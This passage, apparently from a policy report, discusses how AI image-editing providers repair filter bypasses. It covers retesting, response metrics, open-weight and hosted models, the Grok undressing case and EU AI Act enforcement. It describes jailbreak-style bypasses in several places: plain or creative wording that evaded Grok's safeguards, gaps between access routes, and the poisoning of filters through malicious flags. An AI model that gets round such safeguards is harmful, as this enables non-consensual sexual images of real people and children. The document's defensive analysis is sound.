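Peng and colleagues warn that quick repairs may not be enough when a single output can cause substantial harm. With intimate images, improving a filter the next day limits the number of later victims but doesn't help the first woman whose picture someone altered. Quick repair therefore can't replace protection before release.

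Engineers should be able to use proliferation to train a photo editor's input filter without making any nudes, because they can pair new wordings of a request with ordinary photographs of clothed, consenting adults. Training an output filter is harder because it requires nude images.

#### Later systems

Several later projects have tried to make such updates routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unusual-looking prompts as possible attacks and learns from them. It reached its best defence after a median of two update steps, and afterwards still had an F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts. F1 falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak research and datasets and adds what it finds to its reference material. This would be less useful against methods that people share only in private forums.

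The best evidence from a live product comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how several AI agents help update the text filter sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. The agents then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training requests, check them, retrain the filter and test it.

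An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat or the final release review. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over after it failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data.

Requests to undress someone often look ordinary, so methods that look for unusual requests could miss them. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their own six threats, it never reacted to two that were written in everyday language. They were comparing a rival with their own product, but the ordinary wording is a convincing explanation for the misses.

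Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones in correcting a bypass. Before its update, Sangfor's filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, apparently because it associated role-play with attacks. Afterwards it blocked 1.7% of them and caught slightly more of the harmful ones, so a repair doesn't have to increase over-refusal. But Sangfor's system handles only single text exchanges, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a series of photo edits.

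Sangfor also has a person confirm threats, partly to make the system hard to poison. If a photo editor were trained automatically on user flags, the sixty malicious flags in report D in the previous section could train it to refuse requests involving swimwear.

### A worked retest

Suppose the imaginary company has retrained its filter to catch the one-sentence instruction. It first repeats the original request on the repaired product. Then it runs 200 variants that it had already run on the old version. These use different wordings, languages, photographs and orders of steps, and the engineers have never seen them. Finally, it runs legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones.

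| | Before the fix | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variants that produced prohibited material | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

The 95% interval for the success rate is about 24% to 37% before the fix and roughly 0.5% to 5% after it, so luck can't explain the improvement. The fix reduced the success rate by a factor of 15 in this sample, but the true factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 40.

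Running the variants on the old version was necessary because a result of 4 in 200 might otherwise only mean that the testers had written weak variants, most of which would have failed even without the correction.

The four prompts that still succeed deserve more attention than the percentage, and the team should send each one another 30 times. If three never work again and the fourth works 27 times, the product still has a reliable bypass, even though it makes up a small part of the test. The engineers must repair that one too. Once they have seen it, it belongs in the training examples, and the next retest needs new variants.

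Refusals of legitimate requests tripled. The company originally planned to test only 120 such requests, in which case refusals would have risen from about one to four, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests, the increase is clearly real.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people misuse the product. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 swimwear and similar edits use the bypass. The fix then prevents about 28 prohibited pictures and causes about 198 more wrongful refusals, or seven for each picture prevented. That seems acceptable, at least for a while, when the prohibited pictures are nudes of real people. The company should still look at the 20 extra refusals. If most involve breastfeeding photographs, adding a few hundred harmless examples of that kind may bring the wrongful refusal rate back down.

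#### Why the engineers must not see the variants

As in the original test, the people who build the fix should not see the test requests. In the study by Peng and colleagues, for example, a retest with only familiar attacks would have made the text patterns look much better than they were.

AI tools can undermine this separation too. If one language model writes both the training examples and the test variants, the two sets will probably be phrased in similar ways. Different people should write the test variants, or at least a different model with different instructions.

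#### Why testers have to respond to the fix

Even unseen variants of the bypass were written before the repair, but real attackers adapt to it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which an attacker revises the prompt after every failure, while a fixed defence does not improve from the attempts.

After running the fixed set, experienced testers should spend a day or two attacking the repaired product, with a rough description of what changed. They might find that the filter now catches the sentence in English but not in a screenshot, or that the phone app still uses the old filter. The report should list their results separately, because there is no matching figure from before the fix and adding them to the 4 in 200 would make the comparison meaningless.

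#### Why the case stays in the test set

A later update can undo a repair. Engineers may loosen the filter to reduce complaints, or replace the image model with one that responds to instructions differently. The company should therefore keep the original request, some of its variants and legitimate requests that resemble it in a permanent regression set, a collection of old cases that it reruns before every release.

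Each time Sangfor retrains its filter for a new threat, it uses the examples kept from all earlier threats. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Sangfor trains each version from the same starting model, so staff can discard a bad update completely.

The five-point limit compares each version only with the one before, so five updates could in principle lower a score by 25 points. In practice, the score on the first threat, harmful requests written in classical Chinese, was 96.7 after the repair for that threat and 96.2 five updates later. A safer rule would also compare each new version's score with the best earlier score.

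The usual limits on photographs and on material involving children also apply to the regression set. Part of the set should stay hidden from the engineers.

### Measuring the follow-up

A provider can learn most of what it needs to know about its follow-up from four measures, if it defines in advance when each one starts and ends.

- **Time to acknowledge** runs from the arrival of a report to the first reply from a person. An automatic reply doesn't count.
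- **Time to contain** runs from arrival until the reported method and its obvious rewordings stop working for ordinary users, even if the measure is crude.
- **Time to repair** runs from arrival until a lasting correction has passed its retest and is live everywhere the product is available.
- **Recurrence** is the share of repaired cases in which the same method, or a close variant, works again within a set period, such as 90 days.

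Suppose the researcher's report arrives at 9:00 on Monday. A member of staff replies at 10:30, an hour and a half later. Engineers restrict undressing-related edits at 14:00, five hours after the report. The retrained filter passes its retest and is live on every route at 17:00 on Thursday, 80 hours after the report. If a translated version of the instruction works five weeks later, the case counts as a recurrence.

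When a provider finds misuse itself, its response time should be measured from when the monitoring software raises the alert. If it were measured from when someone reads the alert, a company could leave an alert unread all weekend without adding to its response time.

A median repair time can be misleading because it may not reflect cases that stay open. If a company repairs eight of ten cases in two days and leaves two open for 60 days, its median is two days, so it should also publish the number of open cases and the age of the oldest. A company can also achieve a very short repair time by blocking far too much, so it should report the change in wrongful refusals alongside the repair time.

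The number of prohibited pictures that users made between the report and containment is harder to collect than any of the times, but perhaps more useful. A five-hour delay may be harmless if only one researcher knows the method, but not if a popular forum has just published it. If the provider still has its logs, it can estimate the number by running an improved classifier over them.

### When the model is already on other people's computers

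The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, so there is no definite point at which the repair is complete. But the developer can make the corrected version the default download, remove the old one from its official pages and explain why without publishing the bypass method. It can also contact companies that run the model as an online service. Many people will never install a model themselves, so persuading a few popular services to switch may prevent more abuse than any notice to individual downloaders. Useful measures are how soon a corrected version is available, what share of new downloads it gets and how many known services have adopted it.

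Websites that host models have more power than they may seem to. Hugging Face, for example, provides the machines that run its browser apps, called "Spaces". In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They used a language model to read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's text or pictures.

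The review covered only each Space's own code, so it could have missed safeguards inside the model. Seven of nine popular editing models produced a fake nude when asked directly, which suggests that the models usually had no such safeguards.

The researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces returned only an error message, kept no identifying information about users, and did not mention nudity. Of 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, 73% were sexual. Most of those asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was nearly always a woman. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

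Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they didn't advertise theirs for sexual use. That is doubtful, because the study removed only duplicates, so people who got an error and kept rephrasing their request may count several times. Someone who wanted to remove a background may have left after the first error. Even if the true share were half as large, misuse would still be a main use of these tools, and a host could hardly call it unexpected.

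Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. With 1.5 million Spaces, staff can't review each one by hand. The company could instead put a standard output check on every Space that produces images, and let authors replace it only with something at least as good. A free check exists, and the few moderated Spaces typically use it. As a default, it would also block some legitimate adult work unless the author could show how they obtain consent.

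The host can also remove tools that advertise undressing and stop its search from recommending them. Comparing file hashes would catch a re-uploaded identical copy, but not one that someone has trained slightly further. The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publication. A useful retest would repeat the code review on a new sample and send the same plain request to the most popular editing models, using a computer-generated person.

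### Holding a model back

A provider that doubts its filters can also delay a release. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models and that the pause pushed back some launches.

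This is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no incident prompted the delay. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

Holding back a model disrupts customers less than withdrawing one, because none of them depend on it yet. The harm falls mostly on the provider, which loses sales and may fall behind competitors, so the pause is a fairly credible sign that Anthropic takes the weakness seriously. But the passage doesn't specify what test result would end the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether a later release means that the classifiers improved or that the company decided not to wait any longer. Publishing the required result in advance,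 including the permitted rate of wrongful refusals, would let them tell without revealing how to bypass the classifiers.

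## The Grok image-editing case

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X flooded the chatbot Grok with requests to undress people in ordinary photographs, and Grok often did so. Its developer, xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence), and its sister company X restricted the feature several times over the following months, while journalists and researchers kept finding gaps. The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. Most of its dates come from the companies.

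### Three routes to one image editor

People could reach Grok in three ways. An X user could tag the chatbot's account, @Grok, under a post, and it would reply with a picture that anyone reading the thread could see. People could also use "Grok on X", a chatbot built into the social network, or the standalone app and website, which worked without X. Pictures made in these two ways stayed private unless the user shared them. Since July 2025, all three had used the same image model, Grok Imagine, which preserved a person's face better than the previous model had.

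On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone website to make the edit, so restricting only the @Grok account would not affect it.

The requests were mostly simple. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), users asked the chatbot to alter real photographs of women and children by removing clothes, adding bikinis or changing the pose to a sexual one. The companies told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Some users did, but many made plain requests, such as openly asking for a bikini, that the safeguards missed or did not cover. News reports had described Grok undressing women on X in May 2025, so xAI had about seven months' warning that people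 would make such requests.

### The first restrictions

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December, when they learned of the problem. X started its crisis protocol, and both companies searched for prohibited pictures and took action against the users who had made them. The @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

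Outside reports continued on 2 January 2026, when Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to use Grok to put women in bikinis, and French ministers referred the images to prosecutors. X responded to the criticism by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which may have deterred some people but did not change the tool.

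The table shows the main access limits and blocks that followed. The January dates are the ones xAI gave the Canadian regulator, although press reports put the first change on 9 January.

| 2026 | @Grok account | Grok on X | Standalone app and website |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 January | Block on sexualised edits of real people; images for paying users only | No change | No change |
| 14 January | Block continues | Same block, for all users | Same block, for all users |
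| By 19 March | No further change reported | No further change reported | "Imagine" tab for paying users only; non-paying users can make a limited amount in the "Chat" tab |

The first restriction came 11 days after the companies knew, and it took 17 days to cover every route. In between, Futurism reported, paying X users could still undress people in images, and the website still produced extremely graphic pictures for free, some apparently of children. AI Forensics had examined about 800 items from the website and app and judged that almost 10% realistically depicted very young people in sexual activity. WIRED published that finding on 7 January. A week later, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, denied knowing of any nude picture of a minor made with the chatbot.

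The block on @Grok probably had a large effect. More than half of the Grok images that AI Forensics sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. But these figures don't show how many users moved to the website, because outsiders can't easily sample images that stay private.

### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The most widely quoted number in the case is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) explains that the researchers took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, classified them with help from AI, and scaled up the results. A table in The Decoder's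 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, counted as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

Each sampled image therefore represents about 230 others, and the figure of 23,000 is based on roughly 100 images. With so few images, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors in sorting the images could matter more. The CCDH couldn't tell anyone's age from a picture, so it could count only people who looked like children. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 100 would be mistakes, unless a person caught them. The software may also have missed some children.

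Definitions also make a large difference. The New York Times conservatively estimated that 41% of 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The CCDH's 65% also includes men and children. In a sample of about 20,000 images, AI Forensics found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it described only 30 images as showing "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. AI Forensics used different dates and categories, so its count doesn't refute the CCDH's, but it suggests that another reasonable method could give a figure several times smaller.

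"Sexualised" is also a broader term than CSAM, because it can include a child in a bikini. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 CSAM images on X. This treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes every image was CSAM. But the estimate covers only images on X, not those on Grok's website and app, where WIRED found the most explicit material. The Canadian regulator declined to endorse any total, but concluded that sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults were present, partly because the companies hadn't denied it.

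The dates of the sample may be more damaging to the companies than the total. The CCDH's period starts on 29 December, the day after X and xAI say they began investigating, so nearly all of the estimated 3 million sexualised images date from after the companies knew about the problem. Each further day of delay meant roughly 200,000 to 270,000 more images, depending on the count used.

### What testers found afterwards

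According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, the day after xAI says it extended the block to every route. Anyone with the direct web address could still open some pictures from deleted posts. The standalone app was reportedly still undressing real people a week after the block.

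Reuters tested Grok again and reported in early February that it still made sexualised images. It did so even when the user said the person pictured had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This failure is particularly bad because a filter usually can't tell whether the person has consented, and here the user had told Grok that the person had not.

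Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but that creative wording still worked. The difference between women and men suggests that xAI fixed the cases in the news without checking close variants, which a retest of the fix should have included.

Later that month, the Dutch newspaper AD tried the next version, Grok 4.2, and concluded that it "seems to have removed any kind of restraint or limitation". Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* gives the example of a video of the Dutch parliament giving Nazi salutes, so the test is weak evidence about nudity. It is still a reasonable warning that a new version may not keep the old version's restrictions.

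In March, X reported more favourable results to the Canadian regulator. It said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but didn't give the starting number. The block was supposed to stop these edits altogether, so halving the violations would be a modest result. xAI provided no measure of effectiveness for the standalone app and website, and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made there.

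#### The June findings

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a WIRED investigation published in June. WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. Some showed full nudity or sexual acts, and some were realistic enough to pass for real footage. X's safety team had already said in April, after an NBC report on similar material, that it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes or using its tools to undress real people. WIRED's findings concern adults and do not show that Grok.com was still hosting sexual images of children.

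Grok.com does not show when a picture was made, so some of the pictures may have been older than the January filters, but some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the pictures soon disappeared from the site. If the companies could remove them that quickly, they could presumably have searched for them before a journalist did.

In the same investigation, researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about them. Grok still did worse than most of its competitors on the prompts that WIRED tried. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude all refused them, while Gemini refused one and produced a picture for another.

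### What the authorities have done

#### Canada's findings

The Canadian regulator has published the fullest official findings. On 11 June it concluded that X and xAI had broken Canada's privacy law by using people's personal information without valid consent to generate sexualised deepfakes, a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

The regulator found the response too slow, because the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical measures. It also criticised the checks before launch. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of the @Grok account, even though that account published its pictures to everyone in a thread. X did not add Grok Imagine to its own assessment until March 2026. The regulator acknowledged the new layers of safeguards but found that the companies had not shown that these worked.

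X and xAI disagreed with these conclusions. They argued that they were taking all reasonable steps and that users bore the main responsibility for what they generated. The regulator replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to yearly independent audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. The complaint was still unresolved when the regulator published its report.

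#### Ofcom

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open.

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not the standalone Grok service. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act mainly regulates material that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, a gap much like the one in xAI's first restriction.

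Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and has not found that X broke the law. If the evidence supports such a finding, Ofcom will first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X. X corrected this fault, which was not directly connected with the Grok reports.

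#### The European Commission

The Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It had not announced an outcome by 3 December, the day after the AI Act's ban on such systems took effect. The Commission has therefore made no finding on whether X acted quickly enough or whether its corrections worked.

Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that the Digital Services Act required from X. None mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle thinks X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This is one researcher's reading of the law, but if the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave a built-in chatbot out of its reports.

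#### Other data protection authorities and the police

The UK's data protection authority opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. The investigation covers Grok's development as well as its use, so it can examine the standalone service that Ofcom can't. Ireland's authority began an investigation the same month. Neither authority appears to have published findings yet. Also in February, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement calling for strong safeguards and fast removal of such images, but they did not rule on Grok.

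French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, extended the case to sexual deepfakes and searched its Paris offices in February. Musk did not attend a hearing in April. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok-generated images by early March, about half of them involving suspected CSAM.

#### US states

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Nine days later, 35 attorneys general jointly demanded that xAI stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes the claims, which no court has yet decided.

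Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about its restrictions, because users could still make the images through the app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded bypasses, and that limiting @Grok to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. Virginia further alleges that Grok's published instructions told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. Both states rely heavily on news reports, so their lawsuits have so far added little independent evidence. The lawsuits could produce much more if the courts order the companies to hand over internal records.

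xAI, under its new name, replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", suspends accounts and notifies the police.

#### Private lawsuits

Several people have sued xAI over images of themselves, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, and three teenagers from Tennessee. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Unlike damages, such an order would require xAI to change the product. In the Netherlands, Offlimits, an organisation that works against online sexual abuse, has also gone to court over Grok's images.

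The most serious allegation about the corrections, made in a proposed class action in California, is that xAI reused Grok's abusive pictures as training data (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). The claim is unproven, but if it is true, each failure could have made later ones more likely.

xAI has meanwhile gone to court against its users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, its first lawsuit of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By November it had brought at least three. The company is also challenging a Minnesota ban on AI-generated fake nudes, which remained in force in September while the case continued, as Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports. Suing users is consistent with xAI's position that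 they are mainly responsible. It may deter some of them, but it can't show that the safeguards work.

### Closing one route at a time

Restricting @Grok first was defensible because it posted its pictures in public, often in the same thread as the original photograph, where friends and colleagues of the person pictured might see them. But leaving the other routes open for six more days made little sense. They used the same image model, and the "Edit Image" button led from X to the unrestricted website.

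Requiring payment was a weaker measure. It probably reduced the number of images and made some users easier to trace, but anyone willing to subscribe kept access. A payment requirement can support a filter but can't replace one, because a fake nude does the same harm whether or not the person who made it paid.

xAI's later fixes were also partial. Its filters reportedly stopped obvious requests to undress women but not men, and blocking new requests did not remove pictures that Grok.com already hosted. Testing against a simple checklist of access routes, account types, stored pictures and the kinds of people depicted would have exposed most of these gaps before xAI announced that it had dealt with the problem.

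xAI could instead have switched off all editing of photographs of people on 28 December and restored it on each route once the block had passed a test there. Many legitimate users would have lost a feature for perhaps a few weeks. That is a real cost, but a small one next to some 200,000 sexualised images a day.

When the Canadian regulator later asked for a suspension, the companies said their new safeguards made it unnecessary. They may be right that Grok is now much harder to misuse. Outside testers can show that a particular request still works, but only xAI can measure how often its users succeed across all three routes. The quarterly statistics it promised Canada should include that rate and the number of attempts used to calculate it.

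## How regulators judge a provider's follow-up

Canada's regulator judged the corrections to Grok under a privacy law, while Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations under laws for online platforms. Since 2 December 2026, authorities in the EU can also apply the AI Act's ban, which mentions correcting misuse. A provider's follow-up can affect whether it has infringed the ban, what an authority orders it to do and how large its fine is. No authority has yet announced a decision under the ban, so predictions about how strictly authorities will judge corrections are inferred from its wording.

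### Can a failure to correct be an infringement by itself?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires a general tool's safeguards "to correct observed or reported misuse" as well as to prevent it. A company that deletes every misuse report unread would therefore seem to infringe the ban, even if its filter is excellent.

The company could reply that its filter stops anyone from producing the material reproducibly, so there is no infringement whatever it does with the reports. That defence works only until somebody reports a method that succeeds repeatedly, because the company then knows of a reproducible way to produce the material.

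The company could also make a more technical argument, that an authority must judge the product as it was at launch, before anyone had reported misuse. Apart from use by deployers, the ban covers placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the AI Act defines placing on the market as first making the system available in the EU. But this reading would leave the requirement to correct reported misuse with almost no practical effect, and EU courts tend to reject such readings. Hosted providers also release new versions frequently, and a court might treat a major new version as a new launch. The defence is stronger for an open-weight publisher that released one file and never changed it.

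The article requires the system to have safeguards that correct misuse, but it doesn't require a perfect response every time. If staff overlook one report but a working process handles the rest, that probably isn't an infringement. Dozens of unanswered reports would suggest that no such process exists.

The table gives the most likely results for a general tool that people can foreseeably misuse. All four are inferences.

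| Prevention | Correction | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate | Prompt | No infringement |
| Adequate until someone reports a bypass | None | Probably an infringement from some point after the report |
| Inadequate | Prompt | Probably an infringement until the correction works, but with a lighter order and fine |
| Inadequate | None | Clear infringement |

Fixing faults quickly does not excuse a provider for launching with poor preventive safeguards. If it did, a company could skip testing and rely on harm to its first few hundred victims to reveal the faults.

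### How much correction is enough

Recital 12 calls for "adequate corrective measures" when someone observes or reports a bypass, if the measures are reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it. For providers that keep effective control of the system, such as by offering it through a website, safeguards could include "following and reporting methods for misuse cases", which presumably means ways to track misuse and channels for reporting it. The word "could" makes these methods optional, but a hosted provider without them would have to explain how it corrects misuse without tracking it. The recital also requires full compliance with privacy law, so a provider can't justify unlimited logging as a safety measure.

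The recital gives open-source release as an example of a release strategy that affects what is reasonable. An authority can't sensibly order a publisher to recall downloaded copies, but it can ask why the publisher took none of the steps still available, such as replacing the default download.

The recital relaxes only what a company must do after releasing its weights, though this might tempt some companies to release them to avoid follow-up work. Preventive measures must still be reasonable for the specific system, and an authority could expect more of them when later correction will be weak. That last point isn't in the recital, but it follows fairly naturally.

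Neither the article nor the recital sets a deadline. An authority will probably consider how serious the misuse is and how quickly the provider could have acted. A company that can switch off a marking tool within an hour will struggle to justify leaving it on for a week after a credible report of child abuse. Three weeks of retraining may be reasonable if a temporary restriction protects people in the meantime. It is therefore fairer to judge the time taken to contain the misuse separately from the time taken to repair the system.

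Providers and victims' groups can use the consultation on the European Commission's draft guidelines to argue for something more definite, such as an expected time for containing a confirmed bypass.

### Who investigates a provider

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. According to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which can investigate AI systems and enforce the Act's prohibitions.

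The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems, with some exceptions for specialised fields. The first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) from the same company or corporate group as the system. The second is systems built into a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI's image tool in ChatGPT should therefore fall to the AI Office, and so should Grok on X. The imaginary photo-editing company rents its model from another developer, so it would answer to a national authority.

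Several authorities can therefore be responsible for the same bypass. If it works on a developer's own chatbot and on another company's image editor that uses the same model, the AI Office would examine the chatbot and a national authority would examine the editor. They might disagree about whether the same correction was fast enough. A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to assess it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If users were making 100 prohibited pictures a day, they could make about 12,000 before the answer was due. The Office can act sooner, and the provider's duty to correct the problem applies in the meantime.

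The AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. It can also order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and can appoint outside experts to help. Under the EU's older market surveillance regulation, authorities may also obtain product samples under a cover identity. For a photo editor, this would presumably let an inspector open an ordinary account under another name, report a bypass and see how the provider responds.

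### Complaints

Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a system it supervises. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations can all use the online tool, and they need no professional connection to the provider. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a complaint must name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. Complaints about systems the office doesn't supervise go through each country's own procedure.

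The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page says that complainants get a reference number and that the AI Office treats complaints confidentially. The Office tells complainants if a complaint is outside its remit and may refer it elsewhere with their consent. Victims seldom know whose model made a picture, so it makes sense for them to agree to a referral at the start. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people who work with AI providers or deployers. A safety engineer whose warnings about an unfixed bypass have led to no action could use it.

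People can also go straight to court to enforce the ban, according to the European Commission. This could be faster than waiting for an authority to act, but a victim would have to pay for a lawyer and prove technical facts that only the provider knows.

### What an authority can order

Before the AI Office finds an infringement, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The provider can then offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case.

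Good follow-up probably helps a provider most at this stage. Suppose the photo-editing company's supplier faces a case over its own editor. If it has already restricted the affected tool, retrained the filter and published the retest, it can offer to continue this work and send the AI Office quarterly figures. If it has done nothing, it can offer only promises, and the AI Office must reject commitments that cannot ensure compliance. The Office can also reopen a closed case if the supplier breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

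If there is no agreement, the AI Office can order the provider to comply within a reasonable period and to describe what it did. The order could require anything from a new filter to withdrawing the product. Article 79 of the AI Act, which covers systems that present a risk, gives operators at most 15 working days to take corrective action once a market surveillance authority finds that a system doesn't comply. This is the closest thing to a deadline for corrections in the Act, but the authority's finding may come months after the first victim's report.

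A provider that ignores an order from the AI Office can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €730 million, that is up to €100,000 a day. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its enforcement work from a provider that breaks the rules. It has to publish its decisions, so other providers should learn much from the first few about what counts as adequate correction.

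### How follow-up can change the fine

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum fine for infringing the ban depends on a company's size. For most companies, it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is the lower of the two. Companies of the next size up, which the law calls small mid-caps, get the lower maximum for some other infringements but not for this one.

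A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million. If it grows into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million, its maximum rises tenfold to €35 million.

Article 99(7) of the AI Act lists what an authority should consider when it decides whether to impose a fine and how large to make it. Several of the factors concern follow-up directly:

- how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and how badly
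- the technical and organisational measures the company had in place
- how far it cooperated to remedy the infringement
- whether it told the authority about the infringement itself
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently
- what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected.

The article gives no weights or percentages, so nobody can calculate the discount for a fast correction. But speed affects several of these factors. If a bypass produces 100 prohibited pictures a day, a provider that contains it in five hours allows about 20, while one that takes a month allows about 3,000. The slow provider also looks more negligent, because it knew about the bypass for longer. Any money it earned by leaving a paid feature running could count against it, since the list includes financial benefits from the infringement.

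Whether to tell the authority before it finds out is a harder choice. Reporting can reduce a fine, but it may also start the investigation that leads to one. A provider that found and fixed a minor bypass in an afternoon will probably not report it. If hundreds of people have been affected, the authority is likely to hear about it anyway, so the provider has more to gain from reporting first.

### The Digital Services Act

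The Digital Services Act covers many of the services people use to find these tools and share the pictures. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used the Act to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

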